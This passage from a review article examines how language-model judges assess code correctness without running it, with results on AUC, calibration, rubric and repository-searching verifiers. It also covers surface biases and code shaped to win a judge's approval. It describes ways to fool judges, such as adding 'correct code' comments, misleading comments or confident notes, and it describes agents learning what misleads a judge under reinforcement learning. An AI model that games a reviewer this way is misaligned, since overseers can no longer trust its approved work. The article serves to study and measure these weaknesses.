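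Deng and colleagues collected 900 C++ contest programs, which are less likely to have been in the training data. Five models and five people wrote them for 39 problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad. The wrong programs range from ones that fail most tests to ones that are almost correct. Without running any code, Claude Opus 4.8 was 95% accurate on the easier problems and 82% on the harder ones, where the best model in the comparison reached 91%. For 88% of the wrong programs on the harder problems, Opus could support a rejection by writing a small generator whose input made the program fail.

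Deng and colleagues also trained their own judge, Arbiter, which can run code. Its published results on the harder problems imply a false acceptance rate of about 11% and a false rejection rate of about 23%. A version penalized for accepting wrong programs had rates of about 7% and 37%. Both sets of rates are far worse than those on HumanEval-style tasks, but Arbiter is a fairly small model and the problems are newer and much harder.

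It can also be hard to tell which of a judge's verdicts to trust on unfamiliar tasks. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two small open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, judge their own programs in a single word. The researchers then tried to predict whether each verdict was right, using signals such as the probability the model gave its answer. None of the methods carried over reliably between contest problems and practical tasks that use software libraries.

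Even the contest problems come with a full statement of what the program must do, and each program stands alone. A patch to a large project usually has neither advantage.

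## Judging changes to whole repositories

Whether a patch is correct depends on code that the patch doesn't show. If a patch adds a required argument to a function, every call to that function elsewhere in the project has to supply it. If a patch improves a function that the failing feature never calls, the bug remains.

The most common defect may be an omission, which a judge can't find by reading only the changed lines, however carefully. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in Matplotlib that affected the colour of an axis's offset text, the small multiplier such as "1e6" at the end of the axis. The fix has to cover both the horizontal and the vertical axis. Every line of a patch that covered only the horizontal axis might be correct, and a judge would need information about the vertical axis code to reject it.

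Researchers have tried to supply the missing context by training a judge on many past attempts, by having an agent explore the repository and write a checklist, and by letting the judge search the repository.

### What AUC measures

Most of these judges return a score, and the usual way to evaluate them is AUC, the chance that a judge scores a random correct patch above a random defective one. Suppose a judge scores six patches:

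| Patch | Score | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | pass |
| B | 0.8 | fail |
| C | 0.7 | pass |
| D | 0.4 | pass |
| E | 0.3 | fail |
| F | 0.2 | fail |

The three correct patches and three defective ones form nine correct-defective pairs. A scores above all three defective patches, while C and D each score above two of them. Seven of the nine pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUC is 7/9, or 78%. A tie would count as half a pair. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect judge gets 100%.

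The scores work for choosing a single patch, since A scores highest and is correct. They work less well for deciding whether to accept each patch, which requires a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 accepts A, B and C, even though B is defective, and rejects D, which is correct. A threshold above 0.8 excludes B but also rejects C and D, two of the three correct patches.

The AUC also depends on which pairs of patches are compared. Easy tasks get more correct patches than hard ones, so if the pairs mixed patches for different tasks, a judge that could only recognise easy tasks would still score above 50%, even though it would be no help in choosing between two attempts at the same task. Calculating the AUC within each task and then averaging the results avoids this problem.

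### Scorers trained on past attempts

Shum and colleagues trained their judge, SWE-RM, on about 100,000 attempts by coding agents in about 170 repositories, using test results as labels. It reads the patch and the full record of the agent's work, including the files the agent opened and the output of its commands. It therefore sees only the surrounding code that the agent chose to look at. If the agent missed a second place that needed fixing, that code may not be in the record.

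These records are so long that a version of the judge that could read 32,000 tokens could score only 12.5% of the attempts, while a version that could read 256,000 scored them all. When each version chose among 32 attempts per task, the longer limit raised the share of tasks solved from 67.4% to 74.4%.

The finished judge had an AUC of 76.8% on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, pooled across all tasks. Submitting the judge's top choice out of 32 attempts raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved from 67.0% to 74.6%. For a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-Flash, the share rose from 51.6% to 62.0%.

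A good ranking doesn't guarantee that the scores mean what they appear to mean. A scorer is calibrated if about 70% of the attempts it scores near 0.7 are correct, about 90% of those it scores near 0.9, and so on. To measure this, Shum and colleagues sort the attempts into ten bins by score and compute

calibration error = Σ (share of attempts in the bin) × |share correct in the bin − average score in the bin|.

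If only 60% of the attempts with scores near 0.9 are correct, the gap between score and accuracy for that group is 0.3. SWE-RM's calibration error on Qwen3-Coder-Max's attempts was 0.047. A version trained on only 500 attempts had an error of 0.481.

Halving every score would leave the AUC unchanged but ruin the calibration. Conversely, if half of all attempts are correct, a scorer that gives each one 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking.

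Shum and colleagues compared two early scorers that were about equally good at choosing the best attempt, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. They then used each scorer as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the behaviour that earned high rewards more likely. The model improved steadily with the first scorer, but training with the second became unstable and collapsed.

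The second scorer's calibration error was three times as large, and it often gave high scores to failed attempts. Choosing the best attempt depends only on the top score, but training uses all of them, so every inflated score for a failed attempt gives the model a wrong training signal. The second scorer's AUC was also 9.5 percentage points lower, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the damage came from poor calibration and how much from poor ranking.

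A scorer doesn't have to be specially trained. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) used an ordinary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to compare the records of two attempts at a time, without a reference solution. The model scores each attempt on a 20-point scale, and the method averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. It repeats this eight times for each of three criteria: whether the attempt meets the requirements, whether the output has the right form, and whether the logs are free of errors.

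One task was to speed up a slow database query without changing its results. The successful agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its results with those of the new one. The unsuccessful agent never made this comparison on the real database. With a plain 1-to-5 scale, the judge scored the successful attempt higher in 12 of 100 runs and gave both attempts the same score in the other 88. With the finer scale and averaging, it scored the successful attempt higher in 77 runs and lower in 23.

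On SWE-bench Verified, the judge chose among three attempts at each task, one each by Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The three models solved 76.1% of the tasks on average, and a perfect judge would have reached 84.4%. The judge reached 78.2%, 1.4 percentage points more than Claude Opus 4.5 alone, and so achieved about a quarter of the possible gain over the average.

### Checklists written in the repository

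Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, split the work between an agent that explores the repository and a judge that doesn't. The agent reads the issue, searches the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a rubric, a list of short criteria that a good patch should meet. Some criteria concern where the patch makes its changes, and others what the issue asks for, how the code should behave when it runs, or whether the patch avoids tricks such as weakening the tests. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3. The judge then reads the issue, the patch and the rubric, and marks each criterion as met or unmet:

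score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria.

The judge does not receive the record of the coding agent's work, because earlier research found that an agent's reasoning can unduly influence the verdict.

A rubric can expose an omission because it lists the requirements before anyone looks at the patch. In one Matplotlib task, the program crashed when a user trimmed the margins while saving a figure that contained an inset, a small chart inside a larger one. An object needed to measure the inset was missing. A patch by the small model Qwen3-32B returned a box of zero size whenever the object was missing. This stopped the crash and passed the official tests, but the program now trimmed the margins without accounting for the inset. The rubric required the inset to keep its correct position and size, which the patch did not ensure.

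An agent writes more specific criteria for judging a patch if it explores the repository first. For a bug in a parser, a model that saw only the issue wrote that the patch should target "code paths handling relational operators". An agent that had searched the code named the class to change and the method to add, which is much easier to check.

Raghavendra and colleagues tested the rubrics on SWE-bench Verified by choosing among 16 attempts per task:

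| How the attempt was chosen | Qwen3-32B's attempts | Qwen3-Coder-30B's attempts |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% solved | 39.6% solved |
| By running tests that an agent wrote | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| By a judge that read only the issue and the patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| By rubric score | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| By a perfect judge | 51.4% | 65.6% |

When the model wrote rubrics without access to the repository, results fell by 4.0 percentage points on the first set of attempts and 1.4 on the second. On the first set, they were slightly below those of the judge that read only the issue and the patch (36.6% against 37.1%), but on the second they were still higher (52.8% against 50.2%).

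Specific criteria can also be too narrow. A rubric that requires a new method in a particular class will penalise a correct fix made elsewhere. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 examine patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubrics. It classed 54% of the rubrics' criticisms as useful, most often because the patch had missed the underlying cause or an edge case. It classed the other 46% as of little use, for example because they required one particular implementation. GPT-5 had the official fix and tests to compare with, but these are still a model's classifications. They also don't show how common omissions are among patches in general.

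Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, tried to reduce this problem by telling the rubric-writing agent to include only criteria that any correct implementation could meet. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the rubrics, and GPT-5.4 applied them to 7,291 patches that 15 agent systems submitted for SWE-bench Verified. The method is nearly reference-free because the rubric-writing agent never sees the official fix. However, it gets a target number of criteria based on the fix's length, and someone would have to estimate that number for a new task.

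The AUC within a task averaged 82.6% across the 400 tasks that had both passing and failing patches. Every passing patch scored higher than every failing one in 27% of these tasks, but the scores were no better than guessing in 9%.

Of the patches that failed the tests, 17.9% scored at least as high as the average passing patch. One patch for Astropy, a library for astronomers, scored 0.943 even though an indentation error stopped the code from loading. A simple syntax checker would have caught the error. In a Django task, four patches were functionally identical, but three scored 0.76 and the fourth scored 0.24.

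Other patches with high scores failed because the tests were flawed. One Django issue reported a crash when a user entered a year that was out of range. The official test requires the text "0-0-0" in that case, which the issue never mentions. All 15 systems failed the test, and nine of their patches got a perfect rubric score.

The scores also depend on which rubric the agent writes. Scores for the same patch differed by about 0.11 on average between independently written rubrics. Judging a patch again with the same rubric changed its score much less.

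The most worrying result for checking strong agents is that the rubric scores separated passing patches from failing ones less well as the agents improved. Passing patches scored 0.480 higher on average than failing ones for the weakest system, but only 0.062 higher for the strongest. Faulty tests may explain part of this, since they would account for a larger share of a strong system's failures. But a strong agent's defective patches may also meet nearly every criterion and fail on something the rubric does not mention.

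### Judges that search for evidence

A rubric is finished before the judge sees the patch, so nobody goes back to the repository to check how a particular patch fits in. Dockerless, the judge that Zeng and colleagues built, reads the code for evidence without running it:

1. A model reads the issue and the official fix, and writes two to four questions, such as where the fix has to take effect or what else it might break.
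2. For each question, a separate agent searches the repository with read-only commands and returns an answer with the relevant files and line numbers.
3. The model reads the issue, the official fix, the patch under review and the answers, and outputs 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. The probabilities of these two outputs give the score.

The same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, does all three jobs. Zeng and colleagues trained it on examples generated by a larger model, GLM-5, using only those in which GLM-5's verdict matched the test results.

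In the Matplotlib colour bug, the patch under review was correct but written differently from the official fix. An older trained judge, the DeepSWE Verifier, gave it a score of 0.035. Dockerless confirmed that the patch covered both axes and scored it 0.996.

Dockerless judges a patch without running it, but it needs the official fix as a reference. Zeng and colleagues also showed the official fix to the general-purpose models they compared with Dockerless, but those models could not search the repository. The DeepSWE Verifier works from the agent's record and the patch, according to Shum and colleagues. The table gives AUC on two sets of patches, the second from a benchmark that covers several programming languages. Half the patches in each set are correct and half are defective.

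| Judge | Sees the official fix | Searches the repository | SWE-bench Verified | Multi-SWE-bench Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dockerless | yes | yes | 81.0% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | yes | no | 75.9% | 59.5% |
| GLM-5 | yes | no | 73.2% | 62.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | yes | no | 70.7% | 63.9% |
| DeepSWE Verifier | no | no | 66.7% | 62.9% |

The 14-point lead over the DeepSWE Verifier on the first set therefore does not fairly measure what searching adds, since only Dockerless was given the answer. The comparison with GPT-5.4 is fairer, but GPT-5.4 returned only a 0 or 1, while Dockerless returned a fine-grained score. Binary verdicts produce many ties, which can lower the AUC of a judge that could have ranked the patches more finely.

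Half of the patches were correct, so if Zeng and colleagues calculated GPT-5.4's AUC from those verdicts alone, the AUC equals its accuracy. In that case, GPT-5.4 misjudged 24% of the patches in the first set and 40% in the second, even though it had a correct solution to compare them with.

Zeng and colleagues also varied the number of questions. Dockerless had an AUC of 78.3% on the first set with no questions and 81.0% with four. Searching therefore accounts for about half of its lead over GPT-5.4, and the rest may come from training and the finer scores. These differences are uncertain because, with only 250 patches of each kind, an AUC near 80% has a standard error of about two percentage points.

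A judge with access to the repository can still misjudge patches if it is too ready to approve them. *Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave several models each patch, the repository and the text of the official tests, but not the official fix. The models could search the code but not run it. Half of the 128 patches, which came from the SWE-bench-Live benchmark, were defective.

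He and colleagues report F1 for rejection, which combines the share of rejected patches that are defective with the share of defective patches that the judge rejects. An ordinary agent using GLM-5 scored 0.256. There were 64 defective patches, so it failed to reject at least 45 (70%). An agent using a smaller model, Qwen3-Next-80B, scored 0.032, so it rejected at most two of the defective patches.

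Their remedy is a program that withholds the verdict until the model has submitted enough evidence. For each test in a sample, the model must predict the result and cite the lines of code that support its prediction. A verdict of "accepted" requires further checks, including rechecking one prediction and accounting for the tests that the model did not trace. This raised F1 to 0.543 for GLM-5 and 0.496 for the smaller model. The program can check that the cited lines exist, but not whether they support the conclusion. Even with the higher score, GLM-5 failed to reject at least 16 of the 64 defective patches.

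*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) also replaces a bare score with a record of claims and evidence, but lets its agents run checks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, it chose among attempts more accurately than the best earlier method.

### Ranking many attempts and approving one

An AUC of 76% is useful for ranking. Suppose half of an agent's attempts at a task are correct, and a judge with this AUC chooses between two of them. Both are correct a quarter of the time, and only one is correct half of the time. When only one is correct, the judge picks it with probability 0.76. The chosen attempt is therefore correct with probability 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.63, compared with 0.5 for a random choice. Choosing among more attempts can raise this probability further, as the results with SWE-RM show.

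Approving a single patch is much harder. AUC alone doesn't determine the two error rates, but a simple model gives an idea of them. Suppose the scores of correct and defective patches follow two bell curves of equal width. Each threshold then gives one false acceptance rate and one false rejection rate:

| False acceptance rate | False rejection rate if AUC is 76% | False rejection rate if AUC is 81% |
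|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32% | 24% |
| 10% | 61% | 52% |
| 5% | 74% | 66% |
| 1% | 91% | 86% |

If a judge has an AUC of 76%, a team that can tolerate a false acceptance rate of only 5% would have to reject about three quarters of the correct patches. At the threshold in the top row, if half of all patches were defective, about 31% of the patches the judge accepted would be defective. An AUC of 81% is better, but neither judge is safe to use as the only check.

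The top choice can also be wrong because every attempt was wrong. In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-Coder-30B, this happened on about a third of the tasks, even with 16 attempts at each.

### Scores as a replacement for tests in training

Training a coding agent with tests requires a working software environment for every repository. Zeng and colleagues used Dockerless to avoid this in two stages. They first collected 16,000 attempts by a coding agent, had Dockerless pick the best 4,000, and trained Qwen3.5-9B to imitate them. They then continued with reinforcement learning, using the scores as the reward. The table shows the share of tasks solved on three benchmarks:

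| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 59.6% | 41.3% | 32.3% |
| Imitating attempts that Dockerless picked | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with DeepSWE Verifier scores | 60.6% | 47.3% | 34.1% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with Dockerless scores | 62.0% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with real tests | 62.4% | 51.3% | 35.7% |

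On SWE-bench Verified, the model trained with scores from Dockerless solved 62.0% of the tasks and the one trained with real tests solved 62.4%, a difference of two tasks out of 500. But both started from 60.6%, so reinforcement learning added only seven and nine tasks, respectively. On SWE-bench Pro, neither reward made much difference.

The near tie shows that Dockerless can replace tests during a short, 50-step training run in which even real tests helped only a little. A longer run would give the model more opportunity to learn what misleads the judge. The comparison also changed two things at once, because only the agents trained with real tests worked in complete software environments.

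The evidence that Dockerless can select good training examples is somewhat clearer. A model trained to imitate 4,000 attempts picked at random from the same collection scored 58.2%, 44.3% and 32.0% on the three benchmarks, lower on each than with Dockerless's picks. Dockerless needs the official fix, which is available in training because the tasks come from issues already resolved. In this form, it can't be used to review a patch for an open issue.

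SWE-RM needs no official fix, but its best training result came from adding its scores to real test results. Shum and colleagues set the reward to the score plus 1 if the attempt passed the tests, the score alone if it failed, and the score minus 0.5 if the agent didn't finish. A passing attempt therefore never received a lower reward than a failing one, and attempts with the same test result could still receive different rewards. The model trained this way solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for a model trained with tests alone.

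With SWE-RM's scores as the only reward, the model improved faster at first but did less well later in training, probably because some of the scores were wrong. On other benchmarks, scores alone and tests alone gave similar results, with 20.4% and 20.0% on SWE-bench Live and 33.0% and 33.3% on SWE-bench Multilingual. Shum and colleagues also trained a model with a scorer that was about as good at choosing the best attempt but had a lower AUC and worse calibration, and that model solved only 12.0% of SWE-bench Live and 21.0% of SWE-bench Multilingual.

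## Judges' preference for code that looks right

One problem from a beginners' programming contest involves N people travelling through six cities in a fixed order. Each of the five links has a vehicle that leaves every minute, takes one minute to reach the next city, and holds a limited number of people. The task is to find how soon everyone can reach the last city. The smallest vehicle limits how fast the group can travel, so the answer in minutes is N divided by its capacity, rounded up, plus four. If there are ten people and the smallest vehicle holds three, it must make four departures, and the last person arrives after eight minutes.

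In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) showed a model judge a correct program for this task, and the judge accepted it. The judge then rejected three altered copies that behave identically. One had comments that misdescribed the code, one had a comment calling its author inexperienced, and one contained a function that the program never calls.

### Surface bias, random error and leniency

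Let A(c) be the probability that a judge accepts a program c, and let c′ be a copy with different comments, variable names or unused code that gives the same output as c on every input. Then

surface effect = A(c′) − A(c).

The two programs are either both correct or both wrong, so a judge of correctness should treat them alike. A judge has a surface bias if some kind of change shifts its average judgment over many programs.

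Random errors also change verdicts, but they go in both directions and tend to average out. A simple count of changed verdicts includes both random errors and the effects of bias. For example, when Crupi and colleagues tested GPT-4-turbo on rewritten functions, they used only functions that the model had already accepted, so any random change would also have counted as a rejection.

Leniency is a tendency to accept too many programs regardless of how they look. In Moon and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o accepted 36.9% of wrong Python programs that had no comments. When the researchers added the comment "correct code" to these programs, it accepted 49.0%. The 36.9% reflects leniency or missed bugs, and the extra 12.1 percentage points are surface bias.

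The comment "Correct code" made GPT-4o accept more wrong programs and also more correct ones, whose acceptance rate rose from 84.7% to 92.2%. GPT-4o would have accepted fewer wrong programs if the comment had helped it understand the code. The gain on correct programs partly offset the loss on wrong ones, so overall accuracy fell only from 73.9% to 71.6%.

### Six changes that leave behaviour alone

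Moon and colleagues took 200 contest problems in each of C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For each problem, they picked one correct and one wrong program written by people, for a total of 2,000 programs. The wrong programs all ran but produced wrong answers. The researchers deleted the existing comments, then made six kinds of change, one at a time.

Six models judged each version from the task description and the code, and reasoned in writing before giving a verdict. The researchers used settings that keep random variation low, and averaged three runs for the four commercial models. These are the results for GPT-4o on the Python programs:

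| Change to the program | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 15.3% |
| The comment "correct code" | 49.0% | 7.8% |
| Variable names replaced with 24 random letters | 44.6% | 12.7% |
| A comment that an expert wrote the code | 39.2% | 15.4% |
| One unused function | 32.8% | 22.3% |
| A comment that a beginner wrote the code | 29.0% | 20.4% |
| Two or three comments that misdescribe the code | 17.5% | 39.5% |

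GPT-4o judged 63.1% of the wrong programs correctly before the researchers added "correct code" and 51.0% after.

That comment made all six judges more accepting in all five languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, accepted 34.5% of wrong Java programs, up from 15.2%. The two Llama models shifted the most, by about 25 and 29 percentage points on average.

Misleading comments had the opposite effect in all but one comparison, and changed accuracy by 15.3 points on average. The comment about a beginner also led to more rejections in 95% of comparisons, with an average change of 5.6 points. The claim of expertise had a weaker effect. It tended to make GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash more accepting, but not Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

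Random variable names made the judges more accepting in 80% of comparisons, even though such names make code harder for people to read. A single unused function had no consistent effect.

Larger models were not clearly more robust. Misleading comments changed accuracy by an average of 20.8 points for GPT-4o and 16.1 for GPT-4o-mini, and by 19.1 for Llama 3.1 70B and 11.7 for Llama 3.1 8B. But the smaller models had less accuracy to lose. Llama 3.1 8B accepted only 12% of correct Python programs without misleading comments and 2% with them.

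### Longer names and more unused code

Further tests used only Gemini 2.0 Flash and Python. Random one-letter names made the judge slightly stricter, but random names of two or more letters made it more accepting. This second effect grew with the length of the names.

Adding eight unused functions also had a clearer effect than adding one. The judge accepted 53.4% of the wrong programs, up from 36.5%, and rejected 10.7% of the correct ones, down from 20.3%. The extra functions made the programs five to six times as long, so the judge may have been reacting to length, apparent sophistication or both. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the two effects.

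In some of their examples, the bias appeared only in the verdict. When an incorrect program included a comment that it was correct or written by an expert, the judge analysed the code soundly but accepted it anyway. A person who read the analysis could catch such a mistake. When the variables had random names, the analysis itself was wrong.

### Asking for test cases first

Moon and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash write at least three test cases before judging each Python program. The model then worked through the code with these tests in mind, without running it.

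The revised prompt reduced the bias but did not remove it. "Correct code" still increased the share of wrong programs accepted by 6.7 percentage points, compared with 11.7 under the original prompt. It increased the share of correct programs accepted by 8.1 points, almost as much as before. Misleading comments had much less effect.

The method also lowered the judge's average accuracy on unaltered programs from 71.6% to 66.8%, mainly because the judge now rejected 36.2% of the correct ones.

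The model wrote the tests from the task description alone, so the comments could not have influenced them. The remaining bias must have entered when the model used the tests to reason about the code. Running the tests instead would prevent this, since comments don't affect a program's output, though the tests could still be wrong or miss the bug.

### Notes that accompany the code

A judge often sees the code along with text about it, such as an agent's summary of its patch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) tested the effect of such text using CodeJudgeBench's 5,352 pairs of correct and wrong answers. They added short notes describing the two answers but left the answers unchanged. One note described the first answer as a refined revision and the second as the original draft.

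Each pair was judged twice, once with the correct answer first and once with it second. The special quality was always attributed to the first answer, so a bias could help or hurt accuracy depending on whether that answer was correct. The table shows how often the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the first answer on code-generation tasks.

| How the note described the first answer | Chose it when it was correct | Chose it when it was wrong |
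|---|---|---|
| No note | 61.0% | 55.7% |
| Confident and constructive in tone | 92.6% | 91.6% |
| A refined revision | 86.9% | 83.2% |
| In line with an expert handbook | 78.1% | 76.1% |
| Written by the judge's own model family | 63.5% | 53.8% |
| Extended and highly detailed | 30.4% | 27.9% |

The difference between the columns indicates how much the judge used the code. Without a note, it was only 5.3 points, so the judge was already weak. With the note about a confident tone, the difference fell to one point, and the judge chose the first answer more than nine times out of ten whether or not it was correct. The description "extended and highly detailed" made the judge less likely to choose the first answer.

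The bias also made the judge look more reliable. It gave the same verdict twice on 58.6% of the code-generation pairs without a note, and on 86.1% with the note about tone. Repeating a judgment and checking for agreement would therefore not expose this bias.

The other small model, Qwen3-4B, was a better judge, but it gave a usable verdict in only 44% of cases. On easy code-repair pairs, the "refined revision" note changed its accuracy by two or three points, raising it when the first answer was correct and lowering it when that answer was wrong. On hard pairs, the note changed its accuracy by 18 or 19 points. The model may have relied more on the note when it found the code difficult to judge.

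Zhao and colleagues also report large effects for a GPT model, but those results are not usable as evidence. The model's overall accuracy on code generation is exactly 12.48 points above Qwen3-4B's in all twelve conditions. The gap is always 8.50 points for code repair and 19.03 for writing tests. Separate measurements of two models would not produce such constant gaps. This pattern also calls for some caution about the study's other results.

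### What judges and developers prefer

A judge may reasonably be influenced by how code looks when the question is which code a developer would rather use. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of 13 judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with those developers had made between two pieces of AI output. It used about 500 pairs in each of three settings: code completion inside an editor, requested edits to existing code, and chat.

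The judges often changed their choice when the two options swapped places. Even after the researchers discarded those cases, the best judge in each setting agreed with the developers only 56% to 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 68% on completions but 54% on edits. On samples of 30 examples, the majority view of other human annotators matched the original developer's choice 83% of the time for completions, 67% for edits and 70% for chat.

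To find out what caused the disagreements, the researchers drew up criteria such as error handling and clarity. A model marked which option in each pair better met each criterion. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much weight, β, each criterion had in the developers' choices and in each judge's. The gap for a criterion is

β(judge) − β(developers),

so a positive gap means that the judge gave the criterion more weight than the developers did.

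Judges and developers differed significantly in how they weighted eight criteria. In chat, judges gave more weight than developers did to explanations of the code and less to details specific to the user's problem. They gave less weight to clarity on both edits and completions, and on completions they gave more weight to whether the code seemed to do what it should.

The result for completions complicates the idea that judges care more than people about how code looks. However, a model decided which completion seemed more functional by reading the code, so the criterion may reward code that only appears to work. The study also can't show whether the judges or the developers were right about correctness, since a developer may prefer a completion that contains a bug.

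### Preference for a model's own output

A judge may also favour code written by the judge's own model. Higher average scores for that code don't prove bias, because the code may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), a study of model judges in general, therefore compares the scores a judge gives its own answers with independent judgments of their quality.

Crupi and colleagues did something similar for code, with test results as the standard:

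bias = (programs accepted − programs that pass the tests) / all programs.

GPT-4-turbo had a bias of 0.41 for its own Java code. Its bias was 0.35 for GPT-3.5's code and ranged from 0.19 to 0.30 for code by the other six models. The difference between its own code and the rest was statistically significant, but the researchers classed its size as negligible. The other judges did not significantly favour their own code.

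The bias was very different for human-written code. It was negative for every judge, including GPT-4-turbo at −0.47. But the human-written functions were the benchmark's reference solutions, which all pass the tests, so the bias could not have been positive. Models' code often fails the tests, which gives a judge many chances to be too generous.

Comparing only correct functions is fairer. GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human-written functions but 28% of all the correct functions, so it must have rejected less than 28% of the correct ones written by models. Part of this difference may come from task difficulty, because the human solutions cover every task, while the models' correct solutions cover only the tasks that some model could solve.

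### Comments and names as evidence

Programmers write comments and choose names to tell readers what code is for, so it may seem unfair to call a judge biased for using them. Removing them can also make judges less accurate. In CodeJudgeBench, Jiang and colleagues found that judges did better when they saw a model's full answer, with its comments and reasoning, than when they saw only the code. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) similarly treats names as useful signals that may be wrong.

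How much a comment should influence a verdict depends on how often it accompanies correct code and how often it accompanies wrong code:

odds of being correct after seeing the comment = odds before × P(comment | correct) / P(comment | wrong).

Moon and colleagues added "correct code" to every program, so the last fraction was 1 and the comment should not have affected the verdict. The same would apply if a coding agent described all its patches as fully tested. But if an agent expressed doubt mainly when its code was wrong, its comments would be useful evidence.

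The judges' response to misleading comments is easier to defend. In a real project, a comment that contradicts the code can be a sign that somebody misunderstood the task, and a reviewer might reasonably ask for a correction. But Moon and colleagues asked only whether the program did what the task required, and a false comment doesn't change what the program does.

Comments and names that were in the codebase before the patch can help a judge interpret an unclear request. Comments that the agent adds show only what it meant to do, and the judge is also assessing whether it understood the task. An added comment such as "handles empty lists" still gives the judge a claim to check by tracing or running the code on an empty list.

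A team can keep the comments and still check for surface bias. It could have the model judge the patch twice, once as submitted and once without the agent's new comments. If the verdicts differ, the team could run the code or ask a person. Zhao and colleagues recommend similar checks for studies of model judges, such as swapping the order of the answers and making controlled changes to the prompt.

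### What remains unknown about newer models

Nearly all the models in these experiments on code date from 2025 or earlier. No one appears to have published a repeat of Moon and colleagues' experiment with the leading models of late 2026, so the size of the bias in current judges is unknown.

Newer models still seem sensitive to changes that should not matter. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested how well models predict what programs will output, which a judge must do if it can't run the code. GPT-5.2 did substantially worse when the researchers altered the inputs or rewrote the programs without changing their meaning. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* found that changing only the names in a program could change models' conclusions about it.

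*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) reports that coding agents are also sensitive to how the surrounding code is structured, and that the ranking of models by robustness could change when the same models ran in a different agent system. A judge that resists misleading comments when it answers a single prompt might therefore behave differently when it searches a repository as a reviewer.

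Newer judges may be hard to mislead on easy tasks simply because they find most of the bugs. The models in Farrag's study rarely accepted ordinary faulty programs, but they often accepted programs whose faults the available tests had missed. Zhao and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B suggest that surface features matter most when a judge is unsure. If so, a new test of judges should concentrate on programs with these harder-to-find faults.

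## Code shaped to win the judge's approval

Moon and colleagues wrote misleading comments into faulty programs by hand. Programs that mislead a judge can also appear unintentionally whenever the judge's approval decides which programs are kept.

The simplest case is selection, where an agent writes several programs, say 16, and keeps the one the judge rates highest. This makes it more likely to keep a correct program, but also more likely to keep a wrong one whose fault the judge can't detect. Training on the judge's verdicts goes further by changing the agent to write more of the kind of program the judge approves. Both can happen without any intent to deceive. Authors who try to persuade a reviewer can also succeed, including with reviewers already in everyday use.

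### The gap between approval and correctness

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measures how far a judge overrates a set of programs by subtracting the share that are correct from the share that the judge approves. The judge approves some correct programs and some wrong ones, so

approval = accuracy × (1 − FRR) + (1 − accuracy) × FAR,

where accuracy is the share of programs that are correct, and FAR and FRR are the false acceptance and false rejection rates. Subtracting accuracy leaves

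gap = (1 − accuracy) × FAR − accuracy × FRR.

To measure this gap on code, Zhou had a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, write programs for 120 recent LiveCodeBench problems and then judge them without running them. Hidden tests showed that 30% of the programs were correct. The judge accepted 44.5% of the wrong programs and rejected about 12% of the correct ones, so

gap = 0.70 × 0.445 − 0.30 × 0.12 ≈ 0.28.

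Out of 100 such programs, the judge would approve about 58, and 31 of those would be wrong.

A judge with a gap of zero can still be unreliable, because the two kinds of error can cancel out. If half of all programs are correct and both error rates are 30%, the judge approves half of them, but 30% of its verdicts are wrong.

Approval can't exceed 100%, so the gap between approval and accuracy can't exceed 1 − accuracy. If an agent is right 95% of the time, the gap is at most five percentage points, even if the judge accepts every mistake. The gap measures how much a judge inflates an agent's overall success rate, but it is a poor measure of whether the judge would catch a strong agent's rare failures.

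### Choosing among many attempts

Zhou next had the small model write 16 programs for each problem, and worked out what would happen if the judge's verdict decided which one to keep:

| Programs to choose from | Chosen programs that the judge approved | Chosen programs that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 27% |
| 16 | 88% | 29% |

The gap grew from 20 to 59 points, almost entirely because approval rose. (With one program it is 20 points instead of 28 because this calculation also includes programs that got no usable verdict.)

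On a hard problem, all 16 programs may be wrong, and the judge then has 16 chances to make a mistake. If its mistakes were independent, the chance that it accepted at least one of the programs would be

1 − (1 − FAR)¹⁶.

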